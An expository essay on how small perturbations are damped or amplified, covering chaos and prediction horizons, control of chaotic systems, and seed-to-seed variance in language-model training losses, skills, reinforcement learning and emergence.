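# Which quantities in AI development damp small changes and which amplify them

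## What it means to damp or amplify a small change

Small accidents are common in the development of artificial intelligence (AI), and some matter more than others. For example, training a language model, a program that learns to predict text, starts from random choices, such as the initial values of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the order of the data. One number, the seed, fixes these choices. Two runs that differ only in seed reach almost the same loss, which is the model's average error in predicting text, but the resulting models may have different skills.

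Changing the random seed barely changes a model's loss, but it can determine whether the model has a particular skill. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), five runs of a model with 300 million weights, each with a different seed, ended with losses whose standard deviation was about 0.008, which corresponds to a difference of less than one percent in the typical probability the model gives to the right next word. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models from hundreds of seeds to add numbers, then tested them on longer numbers than any in the training data. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two distinct groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly could not.

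A perturbation is a small change to a system, such as a new random seed, a month's delay or one person's decision. The system damps a perturbation if the difference from what would have happened without it shrinks over time, and amplifies it if that difference grows. If the difference stays about the same size, it persists. A threshold, by contrast, is a level at which a gradual change in one quantity switches another from one state to another, so small differences matter only near it. In an exam, for example, one point changes whether a candidate passes only if their score is at the pass mark.

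Whether a small change is damped can depend on which aspect of a quantity we consider: its level at a given date, its growth rate, when it reaches a given mark, or who or what brings that about. Suppose a laboratory drops a project and a rival finishes the same work six weeks later than the laboratory would have. A year on, the general level of the technology may be the same as it would have been, but a different company holds the patents and controls the product, perhaps permanently. The change would then be damped in its effect on the level of the technology, but not in its effect on who owns the result.

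### One delay and three outcomes

If a quantity grows fivefold a year, three months of growth multiplies it by 5^0.25, or about 1.5. An accident that delays it by three months therefore leaves it at about two-thirds of what it would otherwise have been.

For anything that grows exponentially, the ratio is the sensible measure of the gap. The absolute difference is misleading because it grows fivefold in the following year even if the delay stays at three months. The logarithm of the ratio is more convenient still, because it is proportional to the delay.

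| The logarithm of the gap | Gap after six months | Gap after a year | Delay after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| halves every six months (damping) | 1.2 times | 1.1 times | about three weeks |
| stays the same (persisting) | 1.5 times | 1.5 times | three months |
| doubles every six months (amplifying) | 2.2 times | 5 times | twelve months |

All three cases begin with the same accident and are hard to tell apart for the first few weeks. After a year, the gap in the amplifying case is more than four times as large as the gap in the damping case.

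A gap persists when growth resumes at the old rate from a lower starting point. Shrinking or widening requires feedback, where the gap affects its own later size. A thermostat damps changes in temperature because the heating runs more the colder the room gets. A company that has fallen behind can copy what its rivals publish, which narrows the gap, or lose customers whose payments would have funded catching up, which widens it. Often both happen, and the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. Feedback that only makes a quantity grow in proportion to its size, like compound interest, leaves the ratio between the two courses unchanged. For the ratio to widen, the one ahead must also grow at a faster percentage rate, which could happen when AI speeds up AI research.

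Level and growth rate are easy to confuse, but the same event can cause a change that persists in the growth rate and amplifies in the level. If the accident had cut growth from fivefold to fourfold a year and left it there, the growth rate would have stayed lower by the same amount, while the ratio of the level without the accident to the level with it would have grown by a factor of 1.25 every year, reaching nearly 2 after three years.

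A system can also switch between damping and amplifying a small change. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that models trained from different seeds become more alike early in training, then sharply less alike, and then, if they are large enough, slowly more alike again. Measuring the gap between models only once would not reveal these shifts.

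### How far ahead a forecast reaches

A small error in a forecaster's picture of the present behaves like a perturbation, which can shrink or grow as the forecast runs on. In the simplest description, the error is multiplied by the same factor in every unit of time, so after time t it equals the initial error times e^(λt), where λ is its growth rate. The error is damped if λ is negative, stays the same size if λ is zero, and is amplified if λ is positive.

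With a positive λ, every forecast has a prediction horizon, the time after which the initial error has grown too large for the forecast to be useful. Cecconi, Falcioni and Vulpiani, in *Complexity Characterization of Dynamical Systems Through Predictability*, give the standard formula:

T = ln(tolerable error / initial error) / growth rate of error

Because of the logarithm, better measurement is an inefficient way to extend the forecast horizon. Cutting the initial error to a tenth adds a fixed amount to the horizon, 2.3/λ, where λ is the error's growth rate, and each further tenfold cut adds the same amount. Halving the growth rate doubles the horizon, but that rate is usually a property of the system that the forecaster cannot choose.

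Pinball is a good worked example. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) considers an idealised table where a ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each of radius R, with a distance L between them. Suppose the aim is off by a small distance d.

1. The ball hits the curved edge of the disk at a slightly different point, where the surface faces a slightly different way. The difference in angle is at least d/R.
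2. The ball leaves at the same angle at which it arrived, so its new direction is off by twice that, at least 2d/R.
3. It then travels at least the distance L to the next disk, and by the time it arrives it is off by at least 2L/R times d.

If the disks have a radius of 2 cm and are 5 cm apart, 2L/R is 5, so the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce. In twelve bounces, an error the size of an atom, 10^-10 metres, grows by a factor of 5^12 to 2.4 cm, which is more than the radius of a disk. If two balls are launched an atom's width apart, one may hit the third disk squarely while the other misses it.

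Large improvements in the launcher's precision add few bounces to the forecast. According to the formula, a launcher accurate to a micrometre, ten thousand times the width of an atom, allows a useful forecast of about six bounces. Improving it ten-thousandfold, to atomic precision, adds only about six more. Heninger argues that quantum mechanics prevents further gains, because fixing the ball's position any more precisely would make its speed less certain. More intelligence or a faster computer would not help either, since the rules of the motion are simple and completely known.

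Such behaviour is called chaos. Dubé and Després (2000), in *The Control of Dynamical Systems*, define it as motion that follows fixed rules, never settles into repetition, and depends so sensitively on its starting point that a very small deviation there leads to large ones later. The best-known example is a model with only three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963. Its path circles in one of two lobes, which together look like the wings of a butterfly, and crosses to the other at irregular times.

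*The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) explains that Lorenz's later work on the atmosphere was more pessimistic. In his 1963 model, a forecaster can predict as far ahead as he likes if he knows the starting state precisely enough. In 1969 Lorenz argued that more precision may not achieve this in a fluid with motion on many scales, because errors in small eddies double faster than errors in clouds, which double faster than errors in whole storms. Palmer illustrates this with a weather model that is good for seven days. Halving the spacing of its grid adds 3.5 days, the next halving adds 1.75, and so on, so the total approaches 14 days but never passes it, however fine the grid. No one has proved that this limit follows strictly from the equations of fluid motion.

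The formula is a first approximation. The review *Predictability* calls it too naive for any realistic system, because λ is an average over the whole motion while error growth varies from place to place, and because the mathematics behind λ strictly applies only to infinitely small errors. Weather services deal with the variation by running about 50 forecasts from almost identical starting points. The less these forecasts spread apart, the more predictable the atmosphere is that day.

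Some things remain predictable even when particular events are not. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) puts the useful range of weather simulations at about ten days, after which the historical averages for the place give better forecasts. Those forecasts are often good. In January, we can predict that July in Paris will be warmer, but not whether it will rain there on 10 July. Climate in this sense is an aggregate, a total or average over many parts, and an aggregate can be steady while its parts vary greatly.

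The average behaviour of a chaotic system is not always more reliable to forecast than the details. Heninger and Johnson point out that the system's statistics may themselves drift unpredictably, or that the system may have several long-run patterns of behaviour, and its starting point determines which one it falls into. Showing that an aggregate is steady therefore requires checking, in each case, what happened to it after a disturbance.

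### Whether chaos rules out control

Heninger argues that the pinball calculation shows a limit on skill as well as on forecasting, because you cannot plan a strategy that works consistently if you cannot predict what will happen. He writes that professionals get their high scores by catching the ball on a flipper, sending it up a ramp that earns many points and returns it to the flipper, and keeping it away from the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic.

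A LessWrong commenter on the essay *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* used the same observation against the conclusion, arguing that an expert's skill consists of keeping the machine in states where the expert can still act. The objection is sound for pinball scores. The twelve-bounce limit applies to what anyone can foresee after a single launch, so it doesn't limit the score of a player who gets to hit the ball again.

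Many people credit the mathematician John von Neumann, who hoped to use computers to predict and control the weather, with the line "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." According to Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes*, the wording is the physicist Freeman Dyson's recollection of a talk at Princeton around 1950. Dyson thought von Neumann was wrong. In 1985 lectures that Dubé and Després quote, he argued that chaotic motion is generally neither predictable nor controllable, because a small push leads only to some other chaotic motion.

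Five years later Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed a way to do what Dyson had ruled out. A chaotic path typically passes close to many regular loops eventually. Each loop is unstable, so the path soon leaves it, much as a ball rolls off a saddle. In their method, the controller picks one loop, waits for the path to come close, and then adjusts a setting very slightly so that the next pass lands on the loop.

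In one dimension, let x be the distance from the loop, U the factor by which it grows in one step, p the turn of the knob, and V the effect of each unit of turn on the next position. The next distance is then Ux + Vp, which is zero when p = −(U/V)x. Since x is small, p is small too, and it shrinks as the path approaches the loop. The instability helps the controller here because it lets a slight push have a large effect.

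The method has worked on physical systems. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) lists experiments that used it to keep a vibrating metal ribbon, an electronic circuit, a laser, a loop of circulating fluid and an oscillating chemical reaction on chosen orbits. Experimenters can measure and adjust these small laboratory systems at will, which they can't do with the weather.

In *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, Miyoshi and Sun (2022) tested whether a controller with only noisy measurements of a system could keep its path in one wing of the attractor. They used Lorenz's 1963 model as a stand-in for nature. Whenever a forecast showed the path crossing to the other wing, the controller added nudges of about 3% of the typical measurement error. In the main setting, it succeeded in 39 of 40 trials. With nudges ten times as large, it succeeded in only 21.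 Nudges in random directions were ineffective.

The controller also needed forecasts that reached as far as the next crossing. A crossing takes about 2.3 circuits of the path to develop, and the success rate was very low with forecasts shorter than 2.5 circuits. Control in this experiment therefore still depended on prediction. The controller needed new forecasts continually, but it never needed a forecast of the whole path.

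Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) made a more realistic attempt in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*. They simulated a tropical cyclone and let a controller use one-hour forecasts to remove water vapour near the sea surface once an hour for three days. Removing vapour was most effective about 250 km from the storm's centre. The storm weakened in five of six settings, all but the one that allowed the fewest interventions. The areas involved were far smaller than in earlier proposals, but the required drying corresponds to cutting evaporation there by 25–50%, and the areas to be dried keep moving. Even if the storm is controllable in principle, nobody has a practical way to do this over an open ocean.

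Heninger's side concedes much of this. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) accepts that an unpredictable system may be controllable, but the controller must be able to supply a signal of the same sort as the disturbances that the chaos amplifies, and must do so before the error has grown too large. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies this to the weather, where a controller would have to adjust its inputs daily. But the same page rules out a long chain of planned consequences, in which a superintelligent AI makes someone change their tone of voice slightly and foresees every step from there to its goal.

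Heninger seems right on this narrower point. The examples of successful control do not contradict him, because each involves a controller that keeps watching and correcting. Control therefore depends on whether one gets further chances to act, and how soon. Someone who can push a chaotic system only once can change its future, but cannot choose the direction of the change beyond the prediction horizon. Steering requires choosing that direction beforehand. Miyoshi and Sun's random nudges also changed the system's path, but did not keep it where the researchers wanted it.

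### Four questions for each case

One can compare cases as different as a training run and a national law by asking the same four questions about each: what the disturbance was, what the disturbed case is compared with, how the gap between the two changed, and what mechanism explains the change.

All four have clear answers for a training run. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a partly trained neural network and slightly altered one of the two copies, in the extreme case by changing a single weight. They then trained both copies on the same data in the same order and measured how far apart they ended. The altered weight is the disturbance and the untouched copy is the comparison. By repeating the experiment with alterations at different moments, they found that networks are sensitive early in training. The distance between the copies did not grow exponentially,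 so a system can amplify small changes without following the formula for the horizon.

The answers to the other questions can mislead us unless we also know the mechanism. Two students who both score 100% on an easy test have not necessarily become equally good, because harder questions might still separate them. In the same way, a gap between two AI models can vanish from a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, while the models remain as far apart as before. A gap may also close once by luck. To call a quantity damped, we need some reason to expect the gap to close again after the next disturbance.

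History has no comparison run, because nobody can copy the world as it was in 2012, remove one researcher from the copy, and let both run on. AI Impacts describes the old question of whether a single person can have a lasting effect on history as a question about sensitive dependence in societies. It leaves the answer to historians, who disagree.

There are several substitutes for a second run of history without the disturbance, all of them weaker. One can extend the earlier trend past the disturbance and see whether the quantity returns to it, which assumes that the trend would have continued. One can look at a country or company that the disturbance missed, if a similar enough one exists. Independent discoveries of the same thing at about the same time suggest that the result did not depend on one person, although they reveal little about discoveries that nobody made. A simple mathematical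 model can also simulate the missing run, but its results depend on the modeller's assumptions about feedback. If a laboratory pauses for a month and releases its model in June, the record contains only the June release. One has to use one of these substitutes to infer whether the model would otherwise have come out in May, or in June anyway because the chips were late, and the estimated effect of the pause is only as certain as that inference.

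## Training loss across repeated runs

Researchers can repeat a training run with one thing changed and compare the results, which they can't do with historical events. They mostly do this with small models because large runs cost too much to repeat.

### How a loss curve arises

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a token, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token. A probability of 100% gives a loss of 0, and 5% gives about 3.

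At each training step, the program computes the average loss over a batch of text, works out which direction of change in each weight would reduce that loss, and moves the weight a little in that direction. The learning rate sets how far. Over many steps, the loss drops steeply at first and then levels off. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 77 million weights. Its loss on text held back from training fell from 5.48 to 3.92, so the typical probability it gave the right token rose from about 0.4% to 2%.

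If developers choose the model's size and the amount of data well for each budget, the final loss approximately follows a scaling law:

L = L0 + a/C^b

Here C is the computing power used for training, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to past runs. L0 is the loss that would remain with any amount of computing power, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest of the loss, L − L0, is called the reducible loss.

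For language models, b is well below 1. If it is 0.1, for example, ten times the computing power cuts the reducible loss by only about a fifth, and a run that loses a tenth of its computing power ends with about 1% more reducible loss. Large reductions in loss therefore require multiplying computing power many times over, as developers have done.

Joel Hestness and colleagues reported power laws of this kind in 2017, for language models among other systems. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues studied in detail how loss depends on model size, data and computing power in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues asked how to divide a fixed budget between a larger model and more data. According to *Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), they found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate,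 which works out at roughly 20 tokens of text per weight.

A scaling law relates the final losses of many runs, so finding out what happens to a disturbance within a single run requires deliberately disturbing that run.

### One changed weight

Kwok and colleagues compared two copies of one network, mainly a small one that sorts photographs into ten classes. They altered one copy with either random noise or the equivalent of one extra training step, then trained both to the end with every other source of randomness fixed.

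One of their measures was the loss barrier. They mixed the weights of the two finished networks in varying proportions and recorded how far the loss of the mixtures rose above that of the originals. If the loss does not rise, both networks lie in the same valley of low loss. A high barrier means they ended in separate valleys, so averaging two good networks gives a bad one.

At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to produce a barrier. The same disturbances had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through training. After the halfway point, only noise about a tenth as large as the initial weights produced any barrier. The two copies still reached similar performance. Kwok and colleagues also reordered the neurons of one copy to match the other, in case both had learned the same solution with their neurons in a different order. The barriers remained, which suggests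 that the networks had learned different solutions.

Neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier grew exponentially, and sensitivity to new disturbances fell as training went on, so the researchers' term "chaotic" fits the early phase only loosely. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) describes small networks that come closer to textbook chaos. At some learning rates, nearby starting points separate with a positive λ, the growth rate in the formula for the prediction horizon.

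### One changed row of text

Speck and Shepard (2026) later ran a similar experiment on language models in *Learned, Then Lost*. They trained 32 models with 124 million weights each, four from each of eight seeds. The four models from each seed were identical, bit for bit, until step 200 of 9,536. At that step, three of them received a batch in which one row out of 256 was changed to contain a short passage about a real person, a short passage about an invented one, or random characters. The fourth received the unchanged batch for comparison.

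The gap in loss between the disturbed and untouched versions grew to about 0.01 nats within a hundred steps, then shrank slowly to about 0.0015 by the end of training. It followed nearly the same course for all three kinds of text. The models also learned the two prose passages from a single exposure and then forgot them. After fifty steps, they predicted the passage they had seen about 0.04 nats better, but by the end Speck and Shepard could no longer detect an advantage.

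The distance between the weights of disturbed and untouched models, however, grew until about the middle of training and then stayed almost constant, at 44% of the distance between models with different seeds. The loss barrier between them was only 3% of the barrier between seeds, so the disturbed models had moved a long way within nearly the same low-loss valley. This agrees with the timing Kwok and colleagues found, since step 200 is 2% of the way through training.

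The same small accident therefore caused a difference in loss that grew and then shrank, and a difference in weights that grew and then persisted. The learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak while the loss difference was shrinking, so the experiment does not show how much of the damping came from smaller steps and how much from any tendency of the loss itself to recover.

### Equal loss, different predictions

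Two models can have almost the same loss and still disagree often. Liu and colleagues changed the weights of their 77-million-parameter model by about one part in 100,000 at different points in training, then continued training the original and the altered copy on the same data. When the change came at step 2,000 of 5,000, the two models disagreed 1,000 steps later about the most likely next token in 27% of cases, compared with only 1–1.5% when it came at step 4,000.

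In the sensitive case, the two average losses differed by at most 0.06 nats. This is small compared with the disagreement in predictions but larger than the usual gap between complete runs with different seeds.

Near-ties explain much of the contrast. Suppose a model gives "sofa" a probability of 31% and "couch" 30%. A tiny change can make "couch" the top choice while changing the loss on either word by only about 0.03 nats. Such reversals accumulate in a long answer because each word depends on the ones before it. Two hundred steps after the disturbance at step 2,000, fewer than 1% of the texts the two copies wrote were identical.

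Scores also hide differences when gains and losses cancel. On 200 questions about everyday physics, the disturbance at step 2,000 changed 28 answers and left accuracy at exactly 56%. Each question has two possible answers, so 14 must have gone from wrong to right and 14 from right to wrong.

Liu and colleagues found a much weaker effect when they continued training OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1.5 billion weights, from partly or fully trained checkpoints. The gap in loss between copies was damped, falling from 0.0006 nats 200 steps after the disturbance to 0.0002 nats after 1,000 steps. However, the copies still disagreed on the top choice in about 2.3% of cases at both points.

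The small models became most sensitive some time after the start of training, at step 1,500, 2,000 or 3,500 depending on the seed. The learning rate predicted most of the variation in sensitivity. Across ten checkpoints, its correlation with the eventual separation was 0.98. Larger updates evidently let a small difference grow more.

### Fifty complete runs

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public set of repeated runs with detailed records. It has ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The seed sets both the initial weights and the composition of the batches, so the runs differ throughout training.

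Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was consistent between seeds in 48 of the 50 runs, but individual answers were less consistent. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two models agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then settled at about 0.5. If each question has four options and the models choose them equally often, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means two models give the same answer about 62% of the time.

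At the early peak, the models had only begun to give non-random answers, and the researchers suspect that the models shared a wrong default. The peak therefore does not indicate early skill.

Fehlauer and colleagues found the shifts between convergence and divergence in these same models, and the shifts match what the models are learning at each stage. For the first 16 steps, every model treats all tokens as about equally likely. The models converge between steps 16 and 256, when they all learn how common each token is. They diverge from step 256 to about step 2,000, when they start to use context, each in a different way. They then slowly reconverge, and larger models do so faster. The average loss falls throughout, including while the models diverge.

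Reconvergence is also uneven across the vocabulary. Models trained with different seeds end up close on frequent words and on grammatical words such as "the", but further apart on rare words than they were before training. A steady average loss therefore mostly reflects common words.

### Why the loss recovers and the weights do not

Training corrects a difference only if the difference raises the loss. For example, if a model's prediction is the product of its only two weights and the right answer is 6, weights of 2 and 3 solve the task. If an accident changes the 2 to 2.1, the prediction becomes 6.3. Training with small steps brings it back to 6 by adjusting both weights, which end at about 2.03 and 2.95. They don't return to 2 and 3 because any other pair whose product is 6 does equally well.

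A real network has far more equivalent solutions, because reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves every output unchanged. A layer of 100 neurons can be ordered in about 10^158 ways. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) reviews work showing that straight paths between separately trained networks usually cross a barrier of high loss, but often stop doing so once researchers account for these symmetries. Reordering did not remove the barriers in experiments by Kwok and colleagues, so symmetry is not the whole explanation, and some networks of equal quality compute different functions.

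Averaging the loss over many predictions also damps the differences between runs. If two models differed by half a nat on each prediction, at random and independently, their average losses over a million predictions would typically differ by only 0.0005 nats. The losses of complete runs differ by more than this because the differences are not independent: a model that is weak in French is weak on every French sentence. *SPICE* (2026) cites runs of 134-million-weight models in which the standard deviation of the loss between seeds was at most 0.011.

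The loss is therefore steady partly because it leaves out so much about a model. As a result, it is a good quantity to forecast, but similar losses are weak evidence that two models are interchangeable.

### Curves that coincide across model sizes

The regularity extends to the whole course of training. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained models of about 10 to 80 million weights on chess games and small images. They plotted each model's reducible loss, divided by its final value, against the fraction of training completed. The curves for models of different sizes nearly coincided, which the researchers call collapse.

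The reason lies in the form of the scaling law. Let t be the number of training tokens and p the number of weights. With a constant learning rate, and with units that absorb the constants, the loss is well described by a sum of two power laws:

L = L0 + t^−μ + p^−ν

The first term falls as the model sees more data, and the second is smaller for larger models. The computing power is about 6tp, so on a fixed budget a model that is 1% larger must train on 1% less data. That change raises the first term by μ percent of itself and lowers the second by ν percent of itself. At the best division of the budget the two effects cancel:

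μ t^−μ = ν p^−ν

At the end of a well-planned run, the data term is thus always the same multiple of the size term, namely r = ν/μ. At an earlier moment, when a fraction x of training is complete, the data term is larger by a factor of x^−μ. The reducible loss at that moment, divided by its final value, is

(r x^−μ + 1) / (r + 1)

The result does not depend on the size of the model. If μ and ν are both 0.5, for instance, every model has about 21% more reducible loss halfway through training than at the end.

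This agreement disappears when the settings are poor. If training length grows too fast with model size, the data term is no longer a fixed multiple of the size term, so r varies between models and the curves separate. In the chess models, the best training length grew as model size to the power 1.02. When Qiu and colleagues used a power of 1.2 instead, the curves no longer coincided, even though mistakes of this kind worsen the final losses only slightly. In another experiment, they used the same learning rate for networks of every width, although theory calls for adjusting it. The final losses of the smaller networks were virtually identical to those with correct settings, but the rescaled curves already disagreed.

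Most developers lower the learning rate towards zero during training, which changes the shape of the loss curve. The rescaled curves of different model sizes still collapse onto one another, and more tightly than without this decay. For up to the last half of training, they differed less from one another than a single model's unscaled curves did between seeds.

This comparison makes the collapse look a little better than it is. Dividing each curve by its own final value forces all the curves to meet at the end. It also removes random differences that persist through a run, since a run that is slightly worse late in training usually finishes slightly worse too. Collapse shows that the shape of the curve is highly predictable, but it doesn't measure how much the final loss varies between seeds.

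Bergsma and colleagues found the same collapse in language models of 300 million to 3.9 billion weights. The curves collapsed only when models of different sizes had the same number of tokens per weight, the same learning-rate schedule, and the same averaging period, which is the stretch of training over which the program in effect averages its past updates. The averaging period depends on batch size, learning rate and weight decay (a setting that continually shrinks the weights). Changing one of these settings altered the curve, but a compensating change in another restored its shape. The published curves of Meta's Llama-2 models do not collapse, because tokens per weight and the averaging period varied between models.

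*Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar equivalence between runs with the same effective learning rate, which is roughly the size of a step relative to the size of the weights. Three such runs with the same seeds had loss curves about 0.002 apart. Changing only a seed moved the curve four to nine times as far.

### Disturbances that do not fade

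Changing a single weight disturbs a training run only once, and afterward the changed and unchanged copies of the run follow the same rules. A wrong setting or a bug in the code disturbs every step, so the run has no chance to recover.

Bergsma and colleagues encountered such a fault while training a model with 1.8 billion weights. The loss visibly rose only after 90% of training, but comparison with the rescaled curve of a smaller model showed that the run had begun to deviate at about 60%, just when the job restarted on a different set of machines. The cause was a numerical error in the loss computation that occurred only when the program split batches into pieces of certain sizes. After they fixed the code and restarted from a point before the deviation, the run followed the reference curve closely.

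Changing the data has a lasting effect too. Liu and colleagues tested this on their 1.5-billion-weight model with a different optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes. After 1,000 steps on a different stream of text, the model's top choice differed from the original's in 8.7% of cases, compared with at most 1.9% after a one-time disturbance. In their small model, a new batch order shifted the loss by about 0.5 nats within 200 steps. This shift is hard to reconcile with the gaps of around 0.01 between complete runs with different data orders, and it may be a temporary effect of switching mid-training.

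A run with correct settings and sound data can still have a loss spike, a sudden jump in the loss from which it may or may not recover. In PolyPythias, two of the fifty runs had spikes, both at the largest size, and only these two had accuracy outside the normal range for their size. They differed from the other eight runs at that size only in the seed, so a choice that usually has little effect on accuracy had a large effect here.

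Statistics of the weights, such as their overall size and variance, departed from the usual pattern long before the two runs scored worse on tests. But van der Wal and colleagues could reliably predict final accuracy from these statistics only after about 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, too late to save much compute.

Spikes and divergence also occur in larger models. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) reports runs with three seeds for nearly every configuration up to 3.1 billion weights. In one configuration with 1.3 billion weights, two runs trained normally and the third diverged. In commercial-scale runs, engineers watch the loss curve and decide after a spike whether the run has recovered or should go back to an earlier copy of the model. Published loss curves are therefore smooth partly because engineers intervene, much as the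 controller in the butterfly experiment kept correcting the path.

Limiting the size of updates at sensitive moments can also make training more stable in advance. Liu and colleagues used this method to reduce disagreement on the top choice from 35.7% to 0.8% of cases, measured 200 steps after the disturbance. However, it raised the final loss by 0.11 nats, about ten times the usual spread between seeds, so a developer who only wants a good model would not use it.

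### Evidence from larger models

Repeated runs become rare as models grow. *SPICE* used one seed for each configuration of models up to 551 million weights, citing cost and noting that other recent studies do the same. The largest repeated set that van der Wal and colleagues list is ten runs of a model with 7 billion weights, and the intermediate versions from those runs are not public.

The available results suggest that final loss varies little across repeated runs. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on three separately sampled pools of text. The standard deviation of the final loss was between 0.0002 and 0.003, depending on the batch size. Some variation remains even with the same seed, because computers can round numbers differently or add them in a slightly different order. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) repeated eight runs with the same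 nominal seeds and got final losses within 0.003 of the originals.

Test scores vary more than loss at this scale too. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that across eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-weight model, loss on encyclopedia text was fairly stable but scores on many benchmarks varied widely, even when only the initial weights differed. Averaging over tests reduces this variation. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the average score over a group of tasks varied by 0.5 points across three seeds, while the score on a single grammar test varied by 1.6.

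### Reinforcement learning

After learning to predict text, most current models go through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The usual measure is the share of tasks solved. Small differences can grow in an additional way here, because the model learns from its own attempts and a slightly different model makes different attempts.

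Even so, good recipes give repeatable results. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, described progress on mathematics problems with an S-shaped curve:

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R is the share of problems solved after using computing power C, and R0 is the share at the start. A is the ceiling the curve approaches, Cmid is the computing power at which half the gain is reached, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In three independent runs of the researchers' own recipe, the fitted ceilings agreed within about 0.02. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of processor time in a longer run correctly predicted the run's course up to 100,000 hours.

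The choice of recipe mattered more. In the baseline recipe, one set of programs generated the model's attempts and another updated its weights, and rounding made the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. The training rule uses the ratio of those probabilities, so the mismatch affected it directly. Computing the last layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, a gain over four times the margin between repeated runs. The same correction made little difference to a model with 8 billion weights once Khatri and colleagues had adopted the rest of their improved recipe. How strongly reinforcement learning amplifies rounding errors therefore depends on the recipe.

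The measured spread between seeds varies widely. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) found a standard deviation of at most 0.5 percentage points on programming problems for a model with 32 billion weights, and 0.7 to 1.0 points for one with 7 billion. *MLToolBench* (2026) found 0.6 to 1.0 points for a 35-billion-weight model that learned to carry out machine-learning tasks. Both used three seeds, a small number for estimating a spread. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, reports a standard deviation of about 5 points in its own runs.

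Comparing two methods takes about 16 × (standard deviation / gain)² seeds for each method. Confirming a gain of 2 points therefore takes about 100 seeds per method when the standard deviation is 5 points, which almost nobody runs, but only four when it is 1 point.

Forecasts of reinforcement learning also don't extend as far as forecasts of ordinary training. Bergsma and colleagues predicted the shape of a 3.3-billion-parameter model's loss curve from runs that used a thousandth of the computing power. For reinforcement learning, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that extrapolating to as much as twice the computing power was highly reliable in mathematics but more erratic in programming and planning, where training is noisier.

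## Skills and character across nearly identical runs

A model's average loss is a poor measure of any single skill, because few tokens in a large body of text depend on that skill. Suppose one token in 100,000 is a digit in the answer to a long sum. A model that guesses among the ten digits has a loss of about 2.3 nats on such tokens, and a model that can add has a loss near zero. Learning to add then lowers the average loss by about 0.00002 nats, which is hundreds of times smaller than the usual gap between two runs that differ only in random seed. Runs with almost the same loss can therefore differ greatly in skill. They can also differ in character, meaning how they tend to behave in situations that require judgement.

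### The debate over emergence

Researchers first noticed sudden gains in skill when they compared models of different sizes. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described tasks on which small models did about as well as random guessing, while models above a certain size did much better. They called such abilities emergent. If they were right, developers could not use a smooth scaling law for loss to predict which skills their next, larger model would have.

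A year later Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps were an artifact of the choice of score. Suppose a problem counts as solved only if all ten tokens of the answer are right, and each token is right or wrong independently. A model that gets 70% of tokens right solves 3% of the problems. At 80% it solves 11%, and at 90% it solves 35%. The score seems to jump even though the skill improves steadily. A continuous measure, such as the loss on each token, removes the jump.

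Some jumps remain after this correction. Zhao and colleagues cite Schaeffer's own figure that about 8% of the most abrupt tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, stayed abrupt. They also note that scaling studies usually plot one training run at each size. With only one run, researchers can't tell whether every model of that size would acquire a skill or this one happened to.

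### Two clusters of runs

Zhao and colleagues used 200 seeds for each size in their addition experiment, where the scores at many sizes formed a low cluster and a high one. The training problems had up to 35 digits and the test problems had 40. To make it feasible to solve problems longer than those in training, the models wrote their answers backwards, starting with the units, and each digit came with a hint about its position.

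As models grew, the most common score jumped from low to high. The share of runs that scored above 20% rose gradually over the same range of model sizes, and so did the average score of those runs.

A made-up example shows how both can happen at once. Say that successful runs score 0.90, failed runs score 0.05, and a share q of the runs succeeds. The mean score is

mean = 0.90q + 0.05(1 − q)

If a somewhat larger model raises q from 0.4 to 0.6, the mean moves from 0.39 to 0.56. The typical run flips from failure to success, because most runs of the smaller model score 0.05 and most runs of the larger one score 0.90. A researcher who trains just one model of each size could see any of four results:

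| Smaller model | Larger model | Chance | Apparent finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| fails | succeeds | 36% | a breakthrough |
| fails | fails | 24% | no progress |
| succeeds | succeeds | 24% | small models already have the skill |
| succeeds | fails | 16% | larger models are worse |

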